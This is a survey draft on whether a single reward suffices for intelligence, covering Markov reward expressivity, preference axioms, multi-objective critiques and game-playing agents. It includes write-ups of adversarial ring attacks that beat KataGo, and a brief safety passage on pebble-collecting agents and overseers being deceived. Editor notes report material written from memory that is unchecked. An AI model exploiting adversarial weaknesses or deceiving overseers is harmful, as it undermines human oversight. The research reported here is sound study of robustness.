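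*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the whole state of their environment. Agents that act randomly still need to learn about the environment, but the model recovered from them is less accurate. For these agents, the proof requires $\delta$ to be below one half.

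### Why one fixed reward is different

The reward-is-enough hypothesis is about an agent with a single reward, and we can't offer such an agent a series of bets. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, worked out how much we can learn about the environment from the agent's policy. If every environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions is equally likely at the start, learning the best policy for one reward gives exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits of information, as long as the reward isn't the same in every state.

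Specifying a deterministic policy for an environment with 20 states and 5 actions takes about 46 bits. Fully describing the environment requires 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy contains only a very partial world model.

An agent's value estimates can reveal more about its environment than its actions do. In the original corridor, walking from A is worth 0.81, which is 0.9 times the value of B, so we can infer that walking from A leads to B. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) proved that one goal is typically enough to recover a finite environment this way if nothing in it is random. The method fails if two squares have the same value, as when they are equally far from the exit of a maze. If the environment is random, the paper's guarantee requires at least as many goals as states.

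Defenders of the hypothesis could argue that in a rich enough world, maximizing one reward requires pursuing many subgoals, as the squirrel example suggests. An agent that could handle enough subgoals in enough combinations would presumably need much of the knowledge that the theorem describes. But the theorem assumes an agent this versatile, and defenders of the hypothesis have to explain why a single reward would produce one.

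---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. I did not use S5, the course-site copy of the 2021 paper. As I noted after section 2, the tool had blocked access to the paper with an instruction not to look for it under another address, and I have not seen a decision from you about this copy. I therefore took the reply about secondary signals from Sutton's interview and the kitchen robot from Glukhov's quotation. None of the pages covered LeCun (2022), so I wrote that summary from memory and it needs checking.

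## Can a single number express every goal?

Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number the agent receives.

The claim that a single number can express every goal can't be proved or refuted without specifying what counts as a goal and what the reward may depend on. Most of the formal work since 2021 consists of specifying both and working out what follows.

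### Three kinds of task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagined a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through rewards alone. Alice can describe her task in three ways. She can name a set of acceptable policies, such as those that reach the goal in under ten steps on average, and the rewards must then make each of them worth more than any policy outside the set. She can rank policies, perhaps leaving some pairs unranked. Or she can rank trajectories, which are particular sequences of states and actions. For example, she might most prefer trajectories that reach the goal safely within thirty steps, and next those that reach a halfway point within twenty.

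They also restricted the rewards to Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's latest step (the state it was in, what it did and where that led). Most reinforcement learning research uses these rewards.

For each of the three kinds of task, they found cases that no Markov reward can express. Their neatest example has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one of the states. In corridor form, an agent passes two junctions and should turn left at one and right at the other, in either order. Let $l_1$ and $r_1$ be the rewards for turning left and right at the first junction, and $l_2$ and $r_2$ those at the second. The two acceptable policies have returns of $l_1 + \gamma r_2$ and $r_1 + \gamma l_2$. The unacceptable ones, left twice and right twice, have returns of $l_1 + \gamma l_2$ and $r_1 + \gamma r_2$. Both pairs add up to the same total:

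$$(l_1 + \gamma r_2) + (r_1 + \gamma l_2) = (l_1 + \gamma l_2) + (r_1 + \gamma r_2)$$

So the acceptable policies can't both be worth more than both of the others, whatever the four rewards are.

In a blog post with the same title, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) gave the more natural example of a robot that should go all the way around a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and a Markov reward can't depend on that.

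Such tasks aren't rare, at least in tiny environments. Abel and colleagues drew batches of 200 random sets of acceptable policies, mostly for environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any Markov reward, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The team could check this because a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend on how often the policy visits each state. Finding a suitable reward is therefore a linear programming problem, which a computer can solve efficiently, and the same algorithm detects when none exists.

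The junction problem disappears if the agent's state includes its first turn. A reward of 1 for turning the other way at the second junction then expresses the goal. In general, one can make a Markov reward work by putting more of the past into the state, but the number of states can become very large. After fifty junctions there are about $10^{15}$ possible histories, and an agent that treated each as a separate state would never see most of them.

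### Five conditions on preferences

A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, because doubling every reward leaves the agent's preferences between policies unchanged. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the words and grammar of a language, and the preferences they express to its meaning. On this view, two different reward functions can have the same meaning, and we can ask which preferences rewards can express.

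Bowling and colleagues answered that question for goals defined as preferences between histories or lotteries over histories. Below, $A \succsim B$ means $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $A \sim B$ means they are equally good. The mixture $pA + (1-p)C$ gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise, and $t \cdot A$ is $A$ with one extra step $t$ at the start.

| Axiom | In symbols | What it rules out |
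| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$ | Outcomes that one can't compare at all |
| Transitivity | If $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$ | Preferences that go round in a circle |
| Independence | $A \succsim B$ exactly when $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$, for $0<p<1$ | Changing one's mind about $A$ and $B$ because of what might happen instead |
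| Continuity | If $A \succsim B \succsim C$, then $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$ for some $p$ | Outcomes so bad that no chance of them is small enough to accept |
| Temporal $\gamma$-indifference | $\frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \sim \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$ | Preferences about the future that reverse depending on the past |

The first four are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in the 1940s to show when a person's choices maximise expected utility. The fifth is new and looks worse than it is. If $u$ is the utility of a history, it amounts to

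$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

An earlier step can shrink or remove the difference in value between two futures, but it can't reverse their ranking. The junction task breaks this rule because a right turn is better after a left turn and worse after another right turn.

The theorem is that a Markov reward expresses the preferences if and only if all five axioms hold. The utility of a history is then $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)u(h)$, where the discount $\gamma(t)$ can vary between steps. Bowling and colleagues have also published a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

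If the reward may depend on the whole history, the first four axioms are enough. The reward for each step can be the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far, and these amounts add up to the utility of the whole history. A goal that violates only the fifth axiom can therefore still be expressed as a reward if the agent remembers enough of its history, but no amount of memory helps if the goal violates any of the first four.

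Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that completeness, one of these four conditions, suits every goal. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who discusses whether values such as happiness and justice can be compared at all. Being indifferent between two things is different from having no view about how they compare, and a reward can express only the former. A designer could still assign numbers, since an agent has to do something, but doing so would settle a question the designer had left open.

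The way people treat risk also conflicts with independence. In a puzzle named after the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain \$1 million to a lottery with a 10% chance of \$5 million, an 89% chance of \$1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10% chance of \$5 million to an 11% chance of \$1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of \$1 million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain \$1 million to prefer the 11% chance as well. One can call these people irrational. Bowling and colleagues point out that their theorem is about people's goals, which are separate from how people behave.

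Violations of independence that come from a resource limit are harder to dismiss as mistakes. Suppose a taxi firm wants to earn as much as possible while keeping its expected energy use within a limit. Plan A earns 1 and uses exactly the limit. Plan B earns 3 but goes over by one unit, so the firm prefers A. Plan C earns nothing and stays one unit under. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the firm follows C or another plan. Pairing C with B earns 1.5 on average and just meets the limit, while pairing C with A earns only 0.5. The firm now prefers the option with B, which violates independence. This preference is reasonable because the limit applies to average energy use.

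### Risk, priorities and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, worked out what such results mean for three common kinds of task. They require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just put the right one at the top. A Markov reward can always make one particular policy optimal if that policy is a fixed rule for what to do in each state. But training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so it matters how the reward ranks the imperfect ones.

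The first kind of task involves several rewards. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can reproduce the desired ranking of policies only if that reward is a weighted sum of the separate ones. Except in degenerate cases, this rules out giving one aim absolute priority, judging a policy by its worst average score, and counting how many targets it meets.

The second is caution about risk. They give the example of preferring a sure reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model this with a utility that rises more and more slowly as the reward grows. If utility is the square root of the reward, the sure reward has a utility of 2.24 and the gamble an average of 1.66. Unlike the Allais choices, this kind of caution satisfies independence. But if the agent collects coins one at a time, the first adds 1 to the square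 root of the total and the second only 0.41, so a reward that depends only on picking up a coin can't have the right value for both. Skalse and Abate proved that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if a Markov reward ranks all possible trajectories in the same order as the original, its return can differ from the original's only by rescaling and an added constant. They note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where an agent never returns to a state before the end and each state can be reached in only one way.

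Their third, less familiar sort concerns what the agent could do, even if it never does it. An example is the instruction "always be able to return to the start". In any one environment, a designer can list the states with no way back and penalise them. But no single reward works in every environment, and making the list requires the kind of knowledge that the agent was supposed to acquire by itself. Abel and colleagues found similar cases among their tasks, where a suitable reward exists for each of several environments but no single reward works in all of them.

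*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops the continuity axiom. It assumes an outcome so bad that any extra chance of it outweighs every other consideration. No finite penalty can express this preference. With a penalty of a million, for example, an agent will still accept an added risk of just under one in a million for one extra unit of reward. If the other axioms hold, the preferences require two numbers: the chance of avoiding the disaster and the expected reward given that it is avoided. The agent compares options by the first number and uses the second only to break ties.

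This is a fairly mild change to the theory. Under standard discounting conditions, some policy that doesn't randomise is still best from every starting state, which isn't guaranteed for goals with budgets. It is less clear how many people want absolute priorities. A car that gave safety absolute priority would drive at walking pace to avoid the tiniest extra risk of a crash. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that such cases may be uncommon in practice, and that an ordinary reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

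### A robot with two people to look after

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, the best-known reply to the 2021 paper, Vamplew and colleagues argue that intelligent agents usually have several conflicting aims and should receive a vector of rewards, one for each aim. Silver and his co-authors had already argued that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues object that a weighted sum can never select some sensible compromises, which lie in what they call concave regions of the set of best trade-offs.

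For example, suppose a robot looks after two residents of a house and gets a daily score for each. If it spends the day with the first, the scores are (10, 0). If it spends the day with the second, they are (0, 10). If it divides its time, it loses some of the day going back and forth, and the scores are (4, 4).

If the first score has weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and the second has weight $1-w$, the three behaviours are worth $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. One of the first two is always worth at least 5, so no weighting selects the third. But a family that wants each day to be as good as possible for whichever resident has the worse day would choose the third.

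But the robot could toss a coin each morning to choose which resident to spend the day with. Each resident then scores 5 on average, which is more than 4. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the family meant.

| Behaviour | Average scores | Equal weighting | Average of each day's lower score | Lower of the two average scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First resident only | (10, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
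| Second resident only | (0, 10) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both every day | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss each morning | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

If neglecting somebody for a whole day is unacceptable, so is the coin toss, which does it every day. A single number can express this goal if the designer gives one reward each evening, equal to the smaller of the two daily totals. The three original behaviours then earn 0, 0 and 4, and the coin toss earns 0. The reward is Markov as long as the state includes the totals so far, which the robot must track anyway to know whom to visit next. Abel and Ho describe similar recent work, in which an agent takes account of what it has accumulated so that it can pursue goals such as keeping its return within a certain range.

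If the family cares about the lower of the two long-run averages, it should prefer the coin toss to dividing the day, and dividing the day to spending every day with the same resident. A reward can express this preference too, if it depends on earlier days. The designer can keep a running total for each resident and set each day's reward to the rise in the lower of the two totals. Averaged over many days, the reward is about 5 a day for the coin toss, 4 for dividing the day and 0 for always visiting the same resident.

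It would be different if the robot tossed the coin only once and then stayed with the same resident for good. Before the toss, each resident could still expect 5 a day, so a family that cared about the lower of the two expected scores would prefer the toss to dividing the day. This preference again violates independence, and no reward can express it, even with perfect memory. The expected reward from the toss is halfway between the reward for always staying with one resident and the reward for always staying with the other. If both of those are lower than the reward for dividing the day, the expected reward from the toss is lower too.

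Vamplew and colleagues are therefore right about weighted sums, but there are other ways to combine two numbers into one. Their argument holds if the designer adds up scores step by step. If the designer can instead calculate a suitable total at the end, it holds only for goals that depend on each aim's expected score rather than on what actually happens, or that give one aim absolute priority.

### Changing preferences, biology and safety

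Even where a single number is enough, separate rewards may be more useful. Suppose the first resident goes into hospital. A robot trained with equal weights has learned that both one-sided behaviours are worth 5, which doesn't help it choose between them now. A robot that had estimated each resident's score separately could switch immediately. Vamplew and colleagues consider such changes likely over an agent's lifetime, and existing methods already train agents for many possible weightings at once. This is a strong practical argument, but it concerns how quickly an agent can adapt, not whether a reward can express its goal.

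Silver and his co-authors argue that agents with several objectives are a special case, so a solution to the general problem of maximising one cumulative reward would cover them. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the single reward is the special case, because it is a vector with one entry.

Their biological argument is that evolution may have had one objective, but it produced animals with many. Even for salt, the body has separate signals from taste, swallowing and the concentration of the blood. Pain requires an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. Dopamine, which might look like the brain's single reward signal, seems to track the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got. A region at the front of the brain may put different rewards on something like a common scale, but their relative values vary, so that food is worth more to a hungry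 animal.

A single reward can be larger for food when the animal is hungry, provided that hunger is part of the state, so the varying exchange rates don't show that animals need more than one number. The biology does suggest that keeping many signals separate was useful in evolution, as in Byrnes's account of the songbird. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with one reward might develop several internal ones, much as animals did through evolution, but they think it more practical for designers to build them in.

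*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that Bowling and colleagues have settled the reward hypothesis on its own terms, but raises another biological challenge. It treats an organism's final goal as surviving long enough to reproduce, and argues that open-ended evolution is a different kind of goal-directed behaviour from pursuing a fixed objective.

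Vamplew and colleagues raise a safety concern about an example in the 2021 paper, an agent that gets a reward for each round pebble it collects. To get more pebbles, the agent might learn to use tools, persuade people to help and set up a company. Silver and his co-authors meant the example to show how much intelligence it can take to maximise a simple reward. It reminded Vamplew and colleagues of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips.

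In their alternative, the agent learns good policies for many possible trade-offs and then selects one that suits its overseers, who review what happened and can change the trade-off without retraining the agent. If a parrot gets loose in an automated factory, for instance, an agent that has never had to weigh animal safety against production could notice its uncertainty and ask somebody, or shut down. It could later explain which aim it had sacrificed for which, whereas an agent with one reward could only report that its action had the highest expected return. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes abandoning reward functions altogether, partly because maximising reward makes an agent's plans hard to interpret.

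However, separate rewards don't make an agent safe. A pebble collector with a second reward for shells would be just as alarming. The benefit comes from including the things people care about and having someone check the result. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a superintelligent agent might still deceive its overseers.

### Some reward, or the right one?

The 2021 claim is that maximising one of many possible rewards would require intelligence, so it could still hold even if countless goals have no reward that expresses them. To weaken it, a critic would have to find an ability that no simple reward makes useful in any rich environment. Vamplew and colleagues come closest when they argue that cooperation and sophisticated language involve balancing several aims. But the robot's evening reward shows that maximising a single number can require such a balance, which the agent would have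 to learn to achieve.

The results matter much more to anyone who wants an agent to do something specific. That person has to find a reward for a goal that may include a budget, an absolute priority or values they have never compared, and they may not know which environments the agent will end up in. Even a familiar reward can lead to behavior slightly different from what was intended. Abel and colleagues ran a test on a textbook grid with a goal, a fire and a floor on which the agent sometimes slips, and chose two very cautious policies as the acceptable ones. A standard learning algorithm quickly found one of these with a reward designed for the purpose. With the usual +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it often settled on a slightly different policy.

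Bowling and colleagues have an efficient method for turning preferences into a reward when the five axioms hold, but it needs the preferences as input. Vamplew and colleagues doubt that anyone could supply them correctly in one attempt, because people disagree about ethics and their priorities change.

---

This note is for the editor, not part of the section. I did not use S10, another copy of the 2021 paper, because I haven't seen a decision on the access block I mentioned after sections 2 and 3. Everything the section reports from that paper comes from the quotations in Vamplew and colleagues. The figures in the Allais example are from memory and need checking.

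## What do the successes in games show?

Board games avoid most of the difficulty of choosing a reward. The rules determine who has won, so a single number can express the goal exactly. This makes them a good test of whether an agent can learn skilled behaviour by trial and error from a simple reward, and whether it gains other abilities in the process.

### From human games to none

In March 2016, AlphaGo won four of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, then one of the best professionals. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes the most famous moment, AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. Almost all the commentators said no human would play it, and DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human choosing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee thought for more than 12 minutes before replying, and he lost the game.

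AlphaGo learned from human games as well as from trial and error. DeepMind first trained a network to predict millions of moves by human experts, then improved it through self-play. It also trained another network to estimate who would win from a given position.

Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, according to course slides from Rose-Hulman (2024). For each move it ran 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. DeepMind (2017) reported that after 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero was also stronger than AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie.

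The 100–0 result doesn't isolate the effect of dropping human data, because DeepMind had also improved the network's design. A fairer comparison is with a network that DeepMind trained to imitate professional players. That network was better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting professionals' moves and at first played better too, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it after about 24 hours of training. The comparison doesn't show whether a program that began with human games and continued with self-play would have ended up weaker.

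### How AlphaZero learns from the final result

AlphaGo Zero still used one fact specific to Go, that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. AlphaZero didn't use it. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied AlphaZero to chess, shogi and Go with almost identical settings.

AlphaZero has one neural network with two outputs. Given a position $s$, the network produces a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate $v$ of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Its parameters $\theta$ start at random values, so both outputs are worthless at first. Training then repeats four steps:

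1. **Search.** Before each move, the program simulates many continuations. It favours moves that have a high probability, have led to good positions so far, or have had few visits. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program uses $v$ to evaluate it, or the actual result if the game is over.
2. **Play.** The program turns the number of visits to each move into a new set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and picks its move from them. The same network plays both sides.
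3. **Score.** When the game ends, the program labels every position in it with the result $z$, which is +1, 0 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move.
4. **Learn.** The program adjusts the network to reduce the loss

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term measures the error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search. The third keeps the parameters small.

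For example, suppose a position has three legal moves, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, with $v = 0.2$. The search's 100 simulations visit these moves 25, 70 and 5 times, and the player goes on to win. The first term is $(1-0.2)^2 = 0.64$, so training raises $v$. The second term is 1.09 and would fall to its minimum of 0.75 if the network gave the moves probabilities of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. Training therefore makes the second move more likely. The next search starts from better probabilities and can improve on them again.

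This needs some accurate information to start from. Near the end of a game, simulations reach real wins and losses, so the program can evaluate late positions correctly before it can evaluate early ones. Accurate values then spread back to earlier positions, much as they did in the corridor.

The search also explains how AlphaZero can learn even though a game's result carries very little information. The result is one number, but the search produces a new training target for every move. The additional information comes from the rules, which let the program work out where each line of play leads without playing it. An agent with neither the rules nor an accurate model can't do this.

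AlphaZero needed a lot of practice even so. Each training run used 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion positions, and 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated the games. It overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours and the shogi program Elmo in under two. In Go, it took eight hours to overtake the AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. The fully trained versions then played matches of 100 games:

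| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days | 60 | – | 40 |

In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its network must have been very good at choosing which moves to examine. Stockfish had a fixed minute per move and only a gigabyte of memory for storing positions, which may have made the match somewhat easier for AlphaZero.

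*Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that game-playing AI could be both general and strong. The algorithm was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that learned chess can't play Go. The reward-is-enough hypothesis is about the abilities of a single agent, so success in three games by three agents is only indirect evidence for it.

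AlphaZero's method can also teach it the wrong value for a position. If a player in a lost position wins because the opponent blunders, the program labels that position a win. In self-play the opponent has the same blind spots, so such mistakes may go unpunished repeatedly. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) measured this by comparing the results of self-play with the true value of each position, supplied by an oracle. In one game, where perfect play depends on keeping a certain quantity unchanged, ordinary AlphaZero failed badly, even though the final reward was enough to define perfect play. A version with an extra training signal about that quantity succeeded.

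### Searching without the rules

AlphaZero's search uses the rules to calculate the position after each simulated move. MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2020, learns a model to replace this calculation. One part of its network turns the board into an internal state, another predicts the next internal state and the reward after a given action, and a third estimates move probabilities and value. The network is trained to predict rewards, values and moves accurately, but its internal state doesn't have to contain enough information to reconstruct the board.

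MuZero played chess, shogi and Go about as well as AlphaZero, and the same method learned Atari video games. This is probably the clearest support from games for Sutton's view that reward can drive an agent to build a model of its world. However, MuZero could do without the rules only when planning ahead. It still practised in an exact copy of each game, which enforced the rules and provided the result.

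### Abilities nobody asked for

AlphaZero's reward does not measure king safety or the value of a rook. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath and colleagues looked for such concepts inside the network. They gave it chess positions and recorded the activity in each layer at many stages of training. They then tested whether a simple formula could use this activity to predict the score a conventional chess program would give each position for a concept such as king safety.

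Once training had finished, many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from AlphaZero's internal activations, although it had never seen a human game. Many of these concepts became predictable around the time its knowledge of openings developed rapidly. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, compared games from different stages of training and found that AlphaZero learned what the pieces were worth before it learned much about king safety.

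Researchers may be able to read a concept from the network's activity even if the network doesn't use it to choose moves. King safety, for example, might only be correlated with something else the network calculates. But AlphaZero's play suggests that it learned much of what people know about chess. It independently discovered the 12 most popular human openings and played them often during training.

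Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal activity for knowledge that people didn't already have (*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, preprint 2023, journal version 2025). They looked for patterns that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples of it, and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than it fitted human games.

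Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small, and without a comparison group it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from learning the concepts rather than from practice with unusual positions.

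*AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human Go players improved by breaking away from traditional strategies after superhuman programs appeared. So self-play had found strategies useful to people as well as to the programs.

These studies all show abilities at chess or Go. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) found something closer to everyday intelligence in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The simulated world had walls, movable boxes and ramps, and agents could lock objects in place. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move. After that, each hider received +1 at every step when all the hiders were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite rewards, and neither team was rewarded for touching a box.

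The team identified six phases of strategy. At first the agents just ran and chased. After about 25 million rounds, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After about 100 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders soon learned to lock the ramps away first. At around 380 million rounds, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, which worked because of how the simulator handled movement. The hiders eventually responded by locking all the boxes before building.

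This is good evidence that competition can produce tool use without a reward for using tools. Roitblat's objection still partly applies, since the designers supplied the boxes, the ramps and the ability to lock them. But the agents found the strategies themselves, including box riding, which the designers hadn't planned for.

Baker and colleagues also tested whether the agents' skills transferred to new tasks, such as counting objects or building to a plan. They compared the agents with untrained agents and with agents trained on curiosity rewards. Practice at hide-and-seek helped with some of the tasks, but not dramatically, so most of what the agents had learned seems to have been specific to that game.

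### Bluffing at Stratego

In chess and Go, both players can see the whole position. In Stratego, a board wargame, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than $10^{33}$ possible ways. A strong player has to guess what the opponent's pieces are and avoid giving away their own. There is often no single best move, because an opponent can exploit a player who always bluffs, or never bluffs, in the same situation.

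*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a program that learned Stratego without data from human games. It played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, winning 15, losing 1 and drawing 4. The only player to have competed in every world championship since 1997 calls Niemeijer the best ever. Niemeijer earned extra money for each win or draw and had three weeks to look for weaknesses in the program, which could not adapt to him. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

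In games like this, ordinary self-play tends to cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a learner that plays too much rock will learn to play paper against itself, then scissors, then rock again. Ataraxos reduces this problem by penalising policies that are too predictable and by limiting how much each update can change the policy. Both the penalty and the size of the updates start large and shrink during training.

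Before each move in a real game, a second network generates possible identities for the hidden pieces. The program plays out its candidate moves under many of these possibilities and raises the probability of the moves that do best on average. It then picks a move at random according to the new probabilities.

The network that guesses the opponent's hidden pieces learns from the correct answers rather than from reward. Sokota and colleagues could train it this way because the computer knows where every piece is in self-play. Ataraxos supports the claim that winning at Stratego requires something like reasoning about what an opponent is hiding. It also supports Byrnes's point that designers may do better to train different parts of a system with different signals.

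The main training run used 16 graphics processors for a week and 163 million games. The whole system cost a few thousand dollars to train. An earlier DeepMind effort, which didn't reach the level of the top humans, had used about 500 times as much computation and 30 times as many games. The team also used the same techniques to beat leading players at a shorter form of Stratego and to set new records for programs at the cooperative card game Hanabi and at *dou dizhu*, in which two players team up against a third.

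### Weak opponents that beat superhuman programs

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) found a gap in its understanding of the game that a beginner could see. If one goal makes an agent's abilities develop together, we might expect a superhuman Go program to have a unified understanding of the game, without such gaps.

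The opponent trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. It could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to the network's internal parameters. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it.

The first successful opponent tricked KataGo into ending the game too early, and won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. The team blocked this trick and trained a new opponent, which learned to lure KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell sharply just one move before the capture.

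When KataGo searches with 4,096 visits, or simulations, per move, it is much stronger than any human, but the ring attack beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

The attacker loses to human amateurs, and its method is simple enough for a person to copy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

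KataGo is like the corridor agent that could ignore the lamp until a rival controlled it. Large rings are presumably rare when KataGo plays itself, and both sides misjudge them in the same way, so training on the final reward does little to correct the error. An agent that maximised its reward against every possible opponent would have to understand rings. KataGo's weakness is therefore evidence about what an agent learns in practice, and doesn't refute the claim about what maximising reward would require.

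KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of the program's practice games, 0.08% at first, from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original attacker had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, which raised its win rate to 47% against the repaired program with 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this repair again after KataGo had practised for longer, along with two others. In one, attacker and defender took turns training for nine rounds. In the other, the team replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer. The usual type gradually combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, while a vision transformer can relate distant points directly.

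| Repair | Attacker's win rate against the repaired program, with 65,536 visits |
| --- | --- |
| Practice from ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The repairs helped. Programs trained against an attacker usually learned to beat it, and new attacks took more compute. After the nine rounds, a newly trained attacker won 81% of games when the defender had 512 visits, but only 4% when it had 4,096. But the defenders didn't learn how to beat ring attacks in general. The successful attacks were mostly rings of a different size or with different stones inside, which people find about equally easy to deal with. In comments on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer confirmed that even some of the named attacks were still ring attacks. One real exception was an attack in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason,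 though this worked less well against deeper search.

The vision transformer result suggests the usual type of network isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent that is equally strong and chooses moves the same way gives the learner little incentive to explore unusual positions.

The latest KataGo network they tested is from May 2024. More recent evidence is informal. According to a Chinese news report, 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), Ke Jie said in an August 2026 livestream that people could now beat the best programs by playing messy, apparently stupid moves, even after giving the program nine stones. He was sure he would have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about this in 2017. This is a player's opinion, but it is consistent with the weakness persisting.

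Someone who knows the trick can beat KataGo even after giving it a head start, but in ordinary play the world's best player needs a head start to win. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone head start, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Two stones are worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). People still regarded his win as a surprise.

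We don't know whether Ataraxos has similar weaknesses. Its training is meant to make it hard to exploit, but 20 games against a champion are a much milder test than millions of games against an opponent trained to beat it.

### What the successes have in common

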